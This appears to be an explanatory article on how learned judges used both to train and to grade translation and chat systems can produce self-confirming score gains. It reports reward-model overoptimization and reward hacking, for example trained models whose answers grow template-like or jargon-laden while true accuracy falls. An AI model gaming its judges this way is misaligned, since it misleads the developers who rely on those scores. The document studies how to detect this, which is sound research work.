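# Detecting self-confirming improvement when training labels and evaluation come from one family of learned judges

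## How learned judges come to both train and grade a model

A learned judge is a trained model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Machine translation researchers call their judges metrics, while developers of chat assistants use reward models and prompted language models. Judges cost far less than human raters, and developers now use them both to build a system and to measure the result. A training judge helps shape the system, for instance by selecting its training data or rating its outputs, and an evaluating judge produces the scores that developers report as evidence of improvement.

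The training judge and the evaluating judge are often the same model, or closely related models with similar faults. A translation system can then learn to produce features that both judges wrongly reward. Its reported score rises by more than its translations improve, and in bad cases the translations get worse. Such an improvement is self-confirming because the judges agree partly as a result of shared errors.

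### The human ratings behind the judges

Most translation judges learn from human ratings collected by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. WMT has used several rating protocols. The oldest one relevant here is direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires more work from the rater. A professional translator marks each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) assigned 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor one and 0.1 to minor punctuation, so lower totals are better. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise that takes less work. Raters mark errors as minor or major without categorizing them,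 then score the passage from 0 to 100. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) expect this score to be more robust than direct assessment because raters have just looked at the errors they marked.

### Three kinds of learned judge

A regression metric predicts the number that a human rater would give. The best-known example is COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages. COMET's estimator version takes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation, and turns each into a vector: *s*, *h* and *r*. It then compares the vectors by multiplying them element by element and by taking absolute differences, and feeds the joined result

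[*h*; *r*; *h*⊙*s*; *h*⊙*r*; |*h*−*s*|; |*h*−*r*|]

into a small network that outputs one number. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the human rating.

Some judges score translations without a reference, a task known as quality estimation. CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) entered at WMT, feeds only the source and the translation into the network, together. It can therefore score any sentence pair on the web and any output of a system under development. Google's MetricX-25 is a single model that works with or without a reference. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) added a regression output to the language model Gemma 3, whose input specifies whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score.

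These judges can make odd errors. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave the 2022 version of COMET a file of empty lines in place of English–German translations. The file averaged 0.335, while a real system averaged 0.837. A human would have given the empty lines zero. When they replaced a system's Russian output with its Ukrainian output, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. COMET probably scored the empty lines above zero because its training ratings included few or no such cases, and a learned judge is reliable, at best, on the kind of output its raters saw.

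Raters compare two outputs for the same request, and a reward model learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that raters prefer output *a* to output *b* is σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)), where *R* is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward model's score has no natural zero. COMET also has a ranking version that learns from pairs of better and worse translations, but it uses a different objective, which pulls the better translation's vector towards those of the source and the reference and pushes the worse one's away.

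People can use a prompted language model as a judge without training it on ratings themselves. They describe the task in words and ask for a score, a list of errors or a choice between two answers. The organizers of WMT25, the 2025 edition, used a prompt called GEMBA-ESA with two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. What such a judge rewards depends on the prompt and on how its developer trained it, and outsiders cannot inspect much of that training.

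### Four routes from judge to system

Developers can use a learned judge as early as the filtering of training data. Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences scraped from the web, many of them bad, so developers can score every pair with a quality estimation model and keep the best. For an experiment in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) took a pool of 10 million pairs and trained a small language model on the 80,000 that a given judge scored highest. Such filtering is routine, and the WMT25 organizers supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the training data they recommended.

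A judge can also act at the very end, when a finished system has produced several candidate translations and must return one. *N*-best reranking scores each candidate with a quality estimation model and keeps the top one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding puts a reference-based metric to the same use, although no reference exists yet. It lets the candidates stand in as references for one another. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives the rule as choosing the candidate *y* with the largest value of

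(1/*M*) Σⱼ *u*(*y*⁽ʲ⁾, *y*),

where *y*⁽¹⁾ to *y*⁽ᴹ⁾ are samples from the system and *u* is the metric's score for *y* when *y*⁽ʲ⁾ serves as the reference. The winner is the candidate that the metric places closest, on average, to the rest. The cost grows with the square of the number of candidates: Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence, which means about a million comparisons. Of the 36 teams at WMT25, eleven reported MBR decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation separately. Language models can do this job too. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models compare candidates two at a time and kept the winner of the round-robin vote.

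A learned judge becomes part of training when it is used to label preference pairs. The system produces two or more outputs for the same input, and the judge's scores determine which is labelled preferred and which rejected. A method such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then adjusts the system to make the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO began as a way to learn from human choices. Direct Quality Optimization, which appears in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model instead. It produced gains on automatic metrics and in human ratings, so training on a judge's labels can lead to real improvement.

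In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, the judge's score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Repeating this cycle many times can move the system towards outputs unlike any that the judge's human raters saw, whereas a filter can pick only from existing translations. Kocmi and colleagues chose GEMBA-ESA for their automatic ranking partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their candidates, but noted that some participants had used it directly as a reward model.

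### One sentence through the loop

One German sentence in Freitag and colleagues' paper is *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen.* The idiom *mit Ansage* describes something that anyone could have seen coming. One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably", and another that it happened "on cue". The translation model's standard output was the literal "with announcement".

Suppose a developer wants to improve this model with preference pairs and uses CometKiwi to label them. The model produces both the literal version and the one with "predictably". CometKiwi gives the idiomatic version 0.78 and the literal one 0.82 (both scores are invented), perhaps because every source word has a visible counterpart in the literal translation. The literal version becomes the preferred output, and training makes it more probable. If CometKiwi makes the same mistake on thousands of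 other idioms, the model learns to translate idioms word for word in general.

The developer then tests the new model on fresh sentences and follows the common advice to evaluate with a different metric, using COMET rather than CometKiwi. COMET also uses a human reference, so it might catch the fault. But it was trained on many of the same human ratings and is built on a similar pretrained model, so it may overrate literal idioms too. Suppose the average score rises from 0.84 to 0.85. The developer reports an improvement in good faith, but an MQM rater would mark "with announcement" as a mistranslation and could deduct 5 points for it.

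### True gain, apparent gain and judge families

Let *Q* be the quality that the evaluating judge is meant to measure, and let *E* be that judge's score, converted to the same scale. The true gain is the average of *Q* over the new system's outputs minus its average over the old system's outputs on the same inputs. The apparent gain is the same difference computed with *E*. Self-confirming improvement is an apparent gain that exceeds the true gain because the training judge and the evaluating judge share errors. The term excludes apparent gains that are too large for other reasons.

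*Q* can't be observed directly, so careful human ratings usually stand in for it. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT, another regression metric, both to pick outputs and to grade them. On English–German, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the system's BLEURT score from 71.6 to 79.0, above the 75.6 of a professional human translation. Human raters using MQM also found that the output had improved, with error points falling from 2.030 to 1.661 per segment. The gain was real, but BLEURT scored the system above a human translation that had less than a quarter as many error points (0.388 per segment).

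Using one judge twice is the extreme case. More often the judges are different members of a judge family, meaning judges that share a base model, human ratings, training data, provider or prompt design, and so may share errors. Family ties are common in translation, and they cross company lines:

| Judge | Pretrained model underneath | Human ratings used in training |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, ranking version (2020) | XLM-RoBERTa | WMT direct assessments, 2017–2018 |
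| BLEURT v0.2 (2021) | RemBERT | WMT ratings, 2015–2019 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | InfoXLM, RemBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, combined | WMT direct assessments, 2017–2019, then quality estimation data and MQM |
| MetricX-25 (2025) | Gemma 3 | WMT direct assessments, 2015–2023, and MQM, 2020–2023 |

Google built BLEURT, and the translation company Unbabel built CometKiwi with academic partners, but both judges use RemBERT and were trained on WMT ratings from the same years. Newer versions also build on older ones. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) based their 2023 judge on the 2022 model. Using a new base model, as MetricX-25 does, removes one connection between judges, but they still have training ratings in common.

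Pombal and colleagues use the term metric interference for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. They call the interference direct when a metric chooses among finished outputs, and indirect when it affects the system's weights through filtered data or preference training. Self-confirming improvement is a possible result of metric interference, and likely enough to need checking, but a system tuned and graded by related judges may still have improved by as much as its scores suggest.

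### Why translation is the best-documented case

Detecting a self-confirming improvement requires judge scores and human ratings for the same outputs, from systems that trained on judges and from systems that did not. WMT produces this data almost as a by-product. In 2025 its main task covered 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organizers added. The organizers ranked them with automatic judges, then sent a selection, usually about 18 systems per language pair, to human raters. The raters used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. The outputs, references and human judgments are all public, and most teams describe how they built their systems, including any judges they used.

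The organizers know about the problem. Their automatic ranking combined three kinds of judge: prompted language models, reference-based metrics and a quality estimation model. These judges differ more in method than in origin, since the quality estimation model (CometKiwi-XL) and one of the two reference-based metrics (XCOMET-XL) both belong to the COMET family. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organizers warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs, and said that the human ranking would replace it. Human raters ranked the systems in a different order, and the system that had led the automatic ranking was no longer first. WMT (2026) announced that the 2026 edition would have no preliminary automatic ranking and that humans would rate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones.

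Few records of this kind exist for chat assistants. Raters can check a translation against its source text, but there may be no agreed standard for judging an answer to an open question. Companies also seldom publish the outputs and human ratings from their training runs.

### Contamination and noise

Self-confirming improvement is easy to confuse with test-set contamination, in which the system has seen the test material during training. Contamination inflates scores on the leaked texts but does little for others, so the remedy is to test on new texts. For this reason, the WMT organizers collected news articles published in February 2025 and a story posted that April for the 2025 test. New texts do not help when the training labels and the evaluation share an error. A model that has learned to translate idioms literally will do so in new texts too, and a judge that overrates literal translations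 of idioms will still overrate them.

Ordinary noise also differs from shared error in that much of it cancels in an average. Every judge, human or learned, gives somewhat erratic scores to single outputs. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated English–Japanese translations one at a time on a 100-point scale. Two raters of the same translation differed by 20 points on average, and one rater scoring the same translation twice differed by about 10. Showing three translations side by side cut the gap between raters to 17 points. If ratings err independently with a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 400 of them has a standard error of only 1 point. An error that the training judge and the evaluating judge share does not cancel, because training has pushed the system's outputs towards it. Scoring ten times as many sentences with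 the same judge narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the error.

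## How an error shared by two judges becomes an apparent gain

Suppose a system produces 20 candidate translations of a sentence and keeps the one that a training judge scores highest. The winner is probably better than a typical candidate, but the judge probably also overrates it, since overrated candidates are more likely to win. If an evaluating judge makes some of the same errors, it will tend to overrate the winner too. A simple statistical model with invented variances illustrates how large this overrating can get, though the model breaks down under strong optimization.

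### Two judges and one selection

Let the training judge's score be *T* = *Q* + *S* + *U* and the evaluating judge's score be *E* = *Q* + *S* + *V*. *Q* is the candidate's true quality, *S* is the error the judges share, and *U* and *V* are their private errors. Across the candidates for a single prompt, these four variables are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances *q*², *s*², *u*² and *v*². Gains are therefore measured relative to the average candidate.

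The system keeps the best of *n* candidates according to *T*. Let *k* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.87 for 20. The winner's training score then averages *k* sd(*T*), where sd(*T*) = √(*q*² + *s*² + *u*²). For normal variables, the expected value of any quantity *X* at a given training score is *T* × Cov(*X*, *T*)/Var(*T*). Over many winners, *X* therefore averages *k* Cov(*X*, *T*)/sd(*T*). The covariance is *q*² for true quality and *q*² + *s*² for the evaluating judge's score, which gives

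true gain = *k* *q*² / sd(*T*)

apparent gain = *k* (*q*² + *s*²) / sd(*T*).

The private error *V* drops out because choosing a high *T* does not raise it. The apparent gain exceeds the true gain by *k* *s*²/sd(*T*). The spurious share is this excess divided by the apparent gain, which equals *s*²/(*q*² + *s*²).

If *q*² = 1 and *s*² = *u*² = *v*² = 0.5, then sd(*T*) is about 1.41. With 20 candidates, the true gain is 1.32 standard deviations of true quality. The related judge *E* measures a gain of 1.98, a third of which is spurious. If the training judge grades its own selection, all of its error is shared and the gain appears to be 2.64, twice the true figure. An unrelated judge, whose error has variance 1 and is independent of the training judge's, measures a gain of 1.32 on average.

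| Candidates | *k* | True gain | Unrelated judge | Related judge | Training judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 2.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.44 | 4.58 |

The spurious share for the related judge stays at a third however many candidates there are, but the overstatement grows from 0.36 with 4 candidates to 1.15 with 1,000. This overstatement can reverse a comparison between systems even though no system has got worse. With 20 candidates, a rival that truly improved by 1.6 without using any judge would score 1.6 on the related judge and lose to a system whose true gain was 1.32. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of bias in real metrics. Selecting translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than selecting with COMET itself.

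The spurious share is the same for one idealized form of reinforcement learning. When training maximizes a judge's score *T* minus a penalty for departing from the original system, the optimum multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(*λT*), where *λ* sets the strength of optimization. If the variables are normal, this shifts the mean of any quantity *X* by *λ* Cov(*X*, *T*). The true gain is then *λq*² and the apparent gain is *λ*(*q*² + *s*²).

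### What a correlation with human ratings misses

Developers usually choose an evaluating judge by meta-evaluation, often by its correlation with human ratings. In the example, the related and unrelated judges both have a total error variance of 1. On unoptimized outputs, each judge's scores have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with true quality, so developers cannot use this correlation to tell the judges apart.

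Choosing a judge by its correlation with quality can even favour the wrong one. Removing the related judge's private error raises its correlation to 0.82, but the gain it shows is still 1.98. An unrelated judge with an error variance of 3 has a correlation of only 0.5, but the gain it shows is on average the correct 1.32. The unrelated judge is therefore better for measuring the gain, although its noise means that it needs more test items to give a precise answer.

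The two cases differ in whether the judges' errors are correlated. If accurate human ratings stand in for *Q*, a developer can check this by subtracting them from both judges' scores and correlating what remains. The result is 0.5 for the related judge and zero for the unrelated one. The judges' scores alone can't distinguish shared error from real quality, because the covariance between *T* and *E*, which is 1.5 in the example, would be the same if *q*² were 1.5 and there were no shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this more generally for groups of judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

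Only errors that vary among candidates for the same prompt affect the choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a judge that adds a constant to every score and still ranks all outputs correctly. The constant also cancels when a developer subtracts the old system's average from the new one's. For the same reason, an overall correlation can overstate how well a judge selects among candidates if it mainly separates easy prompts from hard ones. In the model, the fraction of the best possible gain that selection achieves equals the correlation between *T* and *Q* within prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but 0.27 within prompts. Selection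 captured 21% of the possible gain, compared with the 27% the model would predict. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, since the judge gave equal scores in 67% of the pairwise comparisons.

Selection also weakens the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality. In the worked example, among the winners from sets of 20 candidates, this correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.62 for the unrelated judge, 0.53 for the related judge and 0.46 for the training judge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that in a model like this one the correlation between the optimized score and quality tends to zero among higher and higher scores, even while quality keeps rising. A weak correlation among optimized outputs therefore does not prove that optimization has failed.

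### Why more test items do not help

Suppose the developer scores the selected translation of each test sentence and a separate unselected one. With 400 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in the related judge's scores is about 1.98 ± 0.17. With 10,000 sentences, the margin is less than ± 0.04. Neither interval contains the true gain of 1.32.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the equivalent problem for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Let *θ* be a system's true accuracy, *q*₁ the fraction of correct answers that the judge passes, and *q*₀ the fraction of wrong answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate tends towards

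*θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀),

however many answers it marks. Imagine a system that is right 60% of the time and a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The pass rate is 62%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge passes 40% of them, the pass rate climbs to 70% with no change in accuracy. The error rates can also differ between systems that have never trained on the judge. When Fiedler compared two language models on mathematics questions, their true accuracies differed by only 0.003, but one judge's raw scores put the slightly better model 0.046 behind.

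More test items do reduce another source of inflated gains, luck in the choice of items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of tasks. The tasks had known answers, so no learned judge was involved. With 16 tasks in the set, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on fresh tasks removes this inflation on average, but it would not remove inflation caused by an error the judges share.

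### Reward model overoptimization

In the model, more selection always improves outputs on average, however large the errors are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with learned judges true quality may rise at first and then fall. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

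The proxy score kept climbing after the gold score had peaked. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the system's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-*n* selection the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 2.05 for 20 candidates. With *d* as its square root, the gold score followed

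*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* selection

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each proxy. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the decline was gentler. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score without improving the best gold score attainable at a given distance. It worked much like stopping early.

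Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise. When both are normal, true quality rises with the proxy score at the rate Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). The same relation underlies the true gain in the two-judge model. Because this rate is constant and positive, such noise cannot explain why true quality peaks and then declines. They attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

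The experiment defines true quality by the gold score, so it cannot detect the gold model's own errors. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the proxies learn this from its labels, and the experiment counts the result as improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying in real use. When the evaluating judge is related to the training judge, growth in their shared error can offset a fall in true quality, so the evaluation score may peak late or never. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a falling score is still good evidence of a problem.

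### How quality can fall while the score rises

A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) produces a peak with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, so it looks excellent. Average quality is 0.743 for a single random output and 0.844 when the judge picks the best of 4, because a good output usually gets the highest score. With 20 candidates, the exploit appears in a third of the samples, and average quality drops to 0.734. With 100 candidates, it drops to 0.466. The judge's average score rises throughout, and an evaluating judge that also preferred the exploit would show the same apparent improvement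 at every step.

This pattern cannot occur under the normal distribution, which makes the relation between score and quality a straight line. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the error depend on quality while keeping both normal. Quality then changes with the score at a rate of (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them. The rate is negative if *c* is below −*a*, which means that errors raise the scores of the worst outputs by far the most. In that case quality declines from the first step, and the score's correlation with human ratings would have been negative all along. For quality to rise and then fall, the relation has to change among the highest-scoring outputs.

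Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution would allow, are one way to get such a change. With these errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one very large error than from high quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if such an error is independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, so the gain disappears. If instead the largest errors belong to the worst outputs, quality can fall below its starting value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which it falls to its minimum. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already distinguished a weak form of the law, where extra optimization is useless, from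 a strong form, where it does harm.

It is unclear how often real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. The harm from heavy tails also depends on the optimization method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rewards, best-of-*n* selection avoids the severe failure possible in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that selection keeps helping, even with heavy-tailed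 scores, if correct answers dominate the top scores.

Quality may rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists cases where it improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines before it improves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of candidates in standard best-of-*n* selection grew.

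### What experiments since 2022 add

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If a proxy learns from *M* comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable true gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Without label noise, the square root of log *M* explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gain. At that rate, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Optimizing to a KL divergence well beyond log *M* risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The results fit a model close to the two-judge model,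 in which optimization means choosing among independent normal draws with imperfect information. However, the gold judge is again a learned model.

Prompted language models can be overoptimized in the same way as reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question. Every 20 steps, they also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores on that set rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

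Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. The size of the gap is therefore weaker evidence than the opposite trends. A bias that grew as the answers changed could still mislead, so they also examined the answers and found them increasingly uniform and template-like. Errors that Claude shared with GPT-4o-mini would have kept Claude's score higher, so they cannot explain its decline and may have hidden part of it.

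*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured true accuracy directly on a legal reasoning task. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After full training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

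Using a more accurate training judge helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel judges rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% under GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

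Even a panel of judges from three companies can share an error if they all use the same rubric. In a further test, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with one trained against the stronger judge. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that did not preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In the two-judge model, the rubric's omissions belong in *S*, and replacing one company's judge with another's does not remove them.

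## What WMT tests of metrics measure, and what they leave out

WMT's yearly meta-evaluation, which guides the choice of translation metrics, measures how closely a metric agrees with raters across a varied set of translation systems. A developer who has tuned a system on a metric needs to know whether the metric still scores that system correctly, which is a narrower question.

### From human ratings to a grade for the metric

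*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of 48 metrics, including the organizers' own baselines, with human ratings of machine translations. Around 20 systems translated the same documents in each of 16 language pairs. To save effort, raters scored translations of only the half of the source passages on which the systems differed most.

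The WMT tests compared metrics with human raters at two levels. At the system level, a good metric ranks whole translation systems in the same order as the raters do. At the segment level, it ranks different translations of the same passage as the raters do.

The system-level measure is soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Plain pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, so a near tie counts as much as a clear win. SPA compares degrees of confidence instead. For systems *k* and *k*′, a permutation test repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and counts how often the shuffled lead of *k* is at least as large as the real one. The resulting *p*-value is close to 0 if *k* is clearly better, about 0.5 if the two are level and close to 1 if *k* is clearly worse. With *K* systems, the formula that Shayegh and Kazemi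 (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, give is equivalent to

SPA = 1 − [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] Σ |*p*ᴴ − *p*ᵐ|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of systems, *p*ᴴ comes from the human ratings and *p*ᵐ from the metric's scores. Here is an invented example with three systems:

| Pair | *p* from raters | *p* from metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
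| B and C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 0.38, so SPA is 1 − 0.38/3, or 0.87. Plain pairwise accuracy would be only 0.67, because the metric scores C above B, while the raters slightly prefer B. If the metric's *p*-value for this pair were 0.98, indicating near certainty that C was better, SPA would drop to 0.78.

Ties complicate segment-level evaluation. Raters using MQM often give two translations the same score, for instance when they find no errors in either, but a regression metric almost never does. WMT25 therefore counted a pair of translations as correct if the metric and the raters preferred the same one, or if both scored the two as tied. Accuracy is the share of pairs that are correct. The organizers treated differences in a metric's scores up to some margin as ties, and chose the margin for each metric that gave it the highest accuracy.

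Suppose raters give four translations of a passage 90, 90, 70 and 40, and a metric gives them 0.86, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.81. Without a margin, the metric gets four of the six pairs right. It misses the tie between the first two translations and reverses the last two. With a margin of 0.02, it gets five right because the first two now tie. The last two also tie, which is still wrong.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

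In 2024, the organizers compared metrics with MQM ratings in three language pairs and with ESA ratings in nine. In both comparisons, neural metrics trained on human ratings did better than BLEU and chrF, older formulas that count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference.

This advantage did not last. In 2025, prompted language models did best at the system level. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places at the segment level. These are baselines that compare a translation with a reference and are not trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis.

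WMT (2026) extended the test to 21 language pairs and asked participants to prioritize eight, including English to Northern Sámi and Czech to Vietnamese. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reproduces the official scores for those eight. The segment-level figure is now a correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in the raters' scores.

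| Metric | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

At the system level, chrF beat all three members of the COMET family. The title of the official findings, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators".

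Several changes could have hurt the COMET family. Test segments used to be single sentences and now contain several. Some language pairs have no human ratings from earlier years to train a metric on. The 2026 references came from people correcting machine output or from automatic selection. More of the systems may also have trained on these metrics or related ones.

### Reading a score difference as a probability

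Few people know how much improvement a COMET gain of 0.01 represents, so researchers have converted score differences into probabilities. The organizers of the 2024 metrics test used a *t*-test to determine whether the MQM ratings of each pair of systems differed significantly. They then fitted a rising curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in the ratings for each difference in a metric's score. The table shows the score differences at which this probability reaches 80%. Its last column shows the much smaller differences at which the metric's own scores are likely to differ significantly.

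| Metric | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Metric's own significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.89–0.97 |
| COMET-22 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.0043–0.0055 |
| CometKiwi | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.0037–0.0056 |

The thresholds are lower if raters' preference need not be statistically significant. Tom Kocmi and others estimated in 2024 that raters prefer the higher-scoring system 80% of the time when the gap is 0.0056 on COMET-22 or 2.34 on BLEU. The hypothetical developer who reported a COMET gain of 0.01 from literal translations of idioms would meet this looser standard but not the stricter one.

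Both kinds of threshold come from comparisons within an existing pool of systems, and they apply to a new system only if its scores relate to quality in the same way. Tuning on the metric changes that relation. If tuning adds 0.0056 to a system's COMET score without improving its translations, and the system then leads a rival by exactly that amount, the two would be level without the tuning. Raters are then about as likely to prefer one as the other, even though the lead meets the threshold for 80% agreement.

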